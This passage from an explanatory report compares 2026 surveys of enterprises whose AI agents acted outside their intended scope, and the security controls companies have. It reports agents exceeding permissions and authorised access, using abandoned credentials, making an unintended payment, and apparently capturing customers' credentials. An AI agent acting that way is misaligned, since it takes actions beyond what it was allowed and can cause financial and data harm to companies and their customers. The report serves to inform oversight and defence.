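The highest figure comes from Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm working for Cequence Security. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 29% of respondents had suffered a measurable impact and 35.6% had caught a near miss. The middle figure comes from Salt Labs, the research arm of Salt Security, and ITPro describes it in *AI agents have a mind of their own*. The lowest comes from a Harris Poll survey for the software firm Dataiku. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) puts the British figure at 53%.

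The 31% counts only incidents that affected the business or its customers. According to Gulf News' *Rapid rogue AI containment remains a challenge*, another 48% of the chief information officers (CIOs) in the Harris survey said their company had caught the problem before it did so. Together they make 79%, so the survey with the lowest headline figure found the highest rate of incidents.

| Survey | Respondents | What counted | Any case | Cases with an impact |
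|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMA for Cequence | 202 IT and security leaders | Action outside the agent's intended scope or authorised access | 65% | 29% |
| Salt Labs | Over 380 security and technology professionals | Action in the past year that was not intended, expected or authorised, including suspected cases | 49.8% | Not comparable |
| Harris for Dataiku | 685 CIOs | Breach of business intent, policy or expectations by an agent working within its technical limits | 79% | 31% |

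EMA and Harris therefore nearly agree about incidents with an impact, although they counted different things. EMA's definition would cover an agent that broke a technical barrier, which Harris's might not, while an agent that offended a customer without exceeding its permissions would fit Harris's more easily. EMA also counted a broad range of impacts. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* lists data exposure, disruption, financial consequences and damage to reputation.

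Salt's figure includes suspected cases, which should raise it. But 14% of its respondents' companies used no agents. If none of those reported a case, the rate among companies with agents was about 58%, which is closer to EMA's. According to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, EMA surveyed only organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were already deploying or evaluating agents.

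Survey answers also depend on the respondent's job. A CIO may hear about policy breaches across the whole company, while a security specialist knows about the systems they monitor. Senior people can also be too optimistic. Help Net Security's *Only 7% of companies are ready for the AI agents they deployed* (2026) describes a survey in which chief executives were far more confident than their security chiefs and CIOs that the company knew about every AI system it used.

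All three sponsors sell products that address the problems they asked about. Cequence and Salt sell security for agents, and Dataiku sells a platform for building and managing them. This gives each sponsor a reason to define an incident broadly and publicise the worst number, though it doesn't make the answers false. Cloud Security Alliance research used yet another wording and found a similar result, with only 8% of organisations saying their agents never exceeded their intended permissions.

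### A company's count and an agent's error rate

These percentages measure the share of companies with at least one case, not the chance that a particular agent will overstep. A company with more agents is therefore more likely to be counted. If each agent independently had a 2% chance per year of an out-of-scope action, a company with ten agents would have an 18% chance of at least one case in a year (1 − 0.98¹⁰). With 50 agents, the chance would be 64%, close to EMA's figure. In the Harris survey, 67% of CIOs estimated that their companies ran more than 50 agents.

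Better monitoring also raises the number of violations that companies see. In the United Arab Emirates, 80% of CIOs in the Harris survey had seen a violation, but only 18% reported an impact, the lowest share of any country.

The surveys also don't measure how often the model was misaligned rather than misconfigured. The wholesaler would answer "yes" about its £38,000 payment whether the cause was error, manipulation, overstepping or someone in IT giving the agent the wrong permissions. A buyer therefore can't use the 65% to choose between models, or to decide whether replacing the model would help more than narrowing the agent's access.

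A better survey would ask which limit the agent crossed in the most recent incident, whether that limit was in its instructions, whether a technical control should have stopped it, and which version of the model it was running. Many companies could not answer these questions. Only 12.5% of Salt's respondents said they could consistently trace every agent's path from the first instruction to the outcome, and more than six in ten would need hours or days to reconstruct what one agent did the day before.

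Companies may also keep serious incidents to themselves. The software firm Workato commissioned a survey of 1,001 senior American IT executives in May. More than a third said their organisation would try to resolve a serious incident without disclosing it (Estado de Minas, *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA*, 2026). Anonymous surveys may therefore capture some incidents that never become public.

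### The controls companies have

EMA's respondents had paused indefinitely or discontinued 30% of their agent pilots. Security concerns were a major factor in 48.5% of those cases, or about one in seven of all pilots. Many abandoned agents still had working credentials. Another agent could find and use them, as at PocketOS, so cancelling a pilot without revoking its credentials leaves part of the risk in place.

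Decideo's *Etude Dataiku* reports that 47% of CIOs in the Harris survey had already switched off more than 20 agents during 2026. This is weaker evidence of caution, because a company may retire an agent just because it isn't useful. Companies were also holding back agents before 2026. Dataiku's *95% of Data Leaders Admit They Can’t Fully Trace AI Decisions* (2025) reports that, as of August 2025, 52% of data executives had delayed or blocked agents because they could not explain the agents' decisions.

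The table gives the share of respondents who reported each control. "Illumio" refers to a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, described in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*.

| Control | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a reliable list of its agents | At most 53% | EMA |
| Can see and audit every action an agent takes | 49% | Illumio |
| Can consistently trace a complete path across all agents | 12.5% | Salt Labs |
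| Can detect and contain an out-of-scope action automatically within minutes | 32.2% | EMA |
| Can automatically stop an agent that behaves unexpectedly | 17.5% | Salt Labs |
| Can reliably contain an agent everywhere in the company within two hours | 10% | Harris for Dataiku |
| Gives agents only the access they need | 32.7% | EMA |
| Checks an agent's authority at the moment it acts | 34.2% | EMA |
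| Counts explicit permission limits among its two main AI controls | About 25% | Illumio |

The figures for stopping agents aren't directly comparable because the surveys asked about different tasks. Salt asked about an automatic stop, EMA also asked about detection, and Harris asked about every system the company runs. A firm might shut down an agent in one application within minutes but need two days to find its copies elsewhere.

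Inventories are incomplete partly because people outside IT set up agents. Six in ten of Workato's respondents agreed that IT had never formally approved most of the agents their organisations used. An owner, a permission list or an off switch is of little use if nobody in the second line knows the agent exists. The wholesaler could start by checking which programs have logged in to its bank, payroll and software accounts, and asking who runs them.

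Companies gave much more reassuring answers to general questions than to specific ones. In EMA's survey, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, nearly three times the share that limited access this way. In Illumio's, 84% said they could see how AI systems accessed their data, but only 49% could audit every action. In the Harris survey, 90% of CIOs were confident they could see all their agents, including those created outside IT, but 81% had no control over unapproved or undeclared agents.

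The June suspension of Claude Fable 5 also affected companies' plans. In July, 75% of CIOs said they planned to use more models to keep their business running, and 74% said they were turning to open-source models as protection against another suspension. The question mentioned the suspension, which probably raised both figures. A plan to use more models also doesn't show that a company has tested them.

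### Simple tasks with broad access

One reading of these surveys is that companies are careful where the risks are greatest. Infosys, an IT services company, and HfS Research studied 500 large businesses for a report published earlier in the year. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks (Das and Aryan, 2026, *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance*). Only 16% had deployed agents across the whole enterprise, and 12% were comfortable giving them broad access to sensitive data.

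Non-vendor research supports this. Melissa Pan led a survey of more than 300 teams with agents in live use. *Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption* (2025) reports that 68% of those agents took fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene. Developers had chosen simple methods because they could not make more ambitious agents reliable. Companies had therefore already limited agents' autonomy before the events of 2026, partly because the agents didn't work well enough.

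Other surveys suggest that companies are giving AI autonomy faster than they are adding controls. In Illumio's survey, 70% of respondents said they now let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Most agreed that limiting access matters more than predicting every threat, yet explicit permission limits ranked last among the main controls, behind guardrails built into the AI, containment outside it, and human oversight.

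Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a security company, blames the difficulty of defining what a new agent should be allowed to do. He says companies plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". His explanation fits what happens with temporary permissions elsewhere, though Illumio benefits if companies believe it.

The 70% covers actions of very different importance. A company that no longer has a person approve refunds under $20 would count, and so would one that lets an agent reconfigure its live servers. About three in ten organisations would let an agent run a security investigation or change a production environment unchecked. That figure is more worrying because those tasks can cause serious damage.

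The first reading seems better supported for tasks and the second for access, and both can be true of the same company. The PocketOS agent had a routine job, and matching invoices is highly rules-based work. But giving an agent a simple job does little to limit the loss if it can also change bank details. The Infosys figures would be more reassuring if they covered what the agents could access as well as what they were supposed to do.

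Human approval doesn't remove the risk either. In January, a person checked more than two-thirds of agents' decisions, according to Help Net Security's *Agentic AI edges closer to everyday production use* (2026). But in a survey of 3,600 managers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million, 87% wanted quicker authorisation for AI projects, and 91% of those also thought their company's system for approving, monitoring and controlling AI needed to be more effective (Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). Speeding up approvals before improving the checks would add to the risk.

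A company can find out which reading applies to it without a survey. The wholesaler could list every irreversible action its agents could technically take, then mark those that need a person's approval outside the agent's control. If more actions are unmarked than a year ago, autonomy has grown faster than control, even if all the agents do simple work.

### JPMorgan and Amazon turn away other people's agents

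The clearest public rules from named companies concern their customers' agents. On 13 October, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts that the bank would not let in just any outside agent. "You don't want rogue agents," he said (Hong, 2026).

The rule bars third parties from collecting a retail customer's banking password and logging in for them. An agent can still read some data, such as a balance, through an approved connector, but it cannot send money or pay bills. The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* reports that the bank has set no date for safeguards that would let agents do more. Letting agents read data but not make payments is a type of permission limit, which few of Illumio's respondents relied on. It works regardless of which model the customer's agent uses.

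JPMorgan runs its own agents, and Dimon said the bank was "not against agents or for agents", according to ABC Money's *Dimon says JPMorgan will not let outside AI agents into customer accounts* (2026). The bank also has a commercial reason to exclude outside agents, because they could move customers' savings to accounts that pay more interest, and it is testing its own tool for moving money to improve returns. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) cites an Axios report that some outside agents had reached customers' accounts and appeared to exceed their instructions, but Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

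Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent from its marketplace in September. It said the agent appeared to capture and store customers' credentials, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents*. Amazon's Conditions of Use, as quoted in Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*, prohibit continued access by an unauthorised agent. Amazon may also prefer customers to shop on its own pages, so security may not be its only reason for the ban.

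These rules can affect a company even if its own agent behaves perfectly. If the wholesaler's agent orders supplies through a website or logs in to a bank with a clerk's password, the website or bank may block it without notice. The wholesaler should check the terms of every outside service its agent uses and ask for a separate login with its own limits. Theo Wasserberg of Embat, a financial technology firm, suggests copying the mandates that let employees act on a company's bank account, with defined limits, two approvals and a record of who authorised what. The wholesaler's bank probably already offers such mandates for clerks, and the wholesaler could ask whether it will accept one for an agent.
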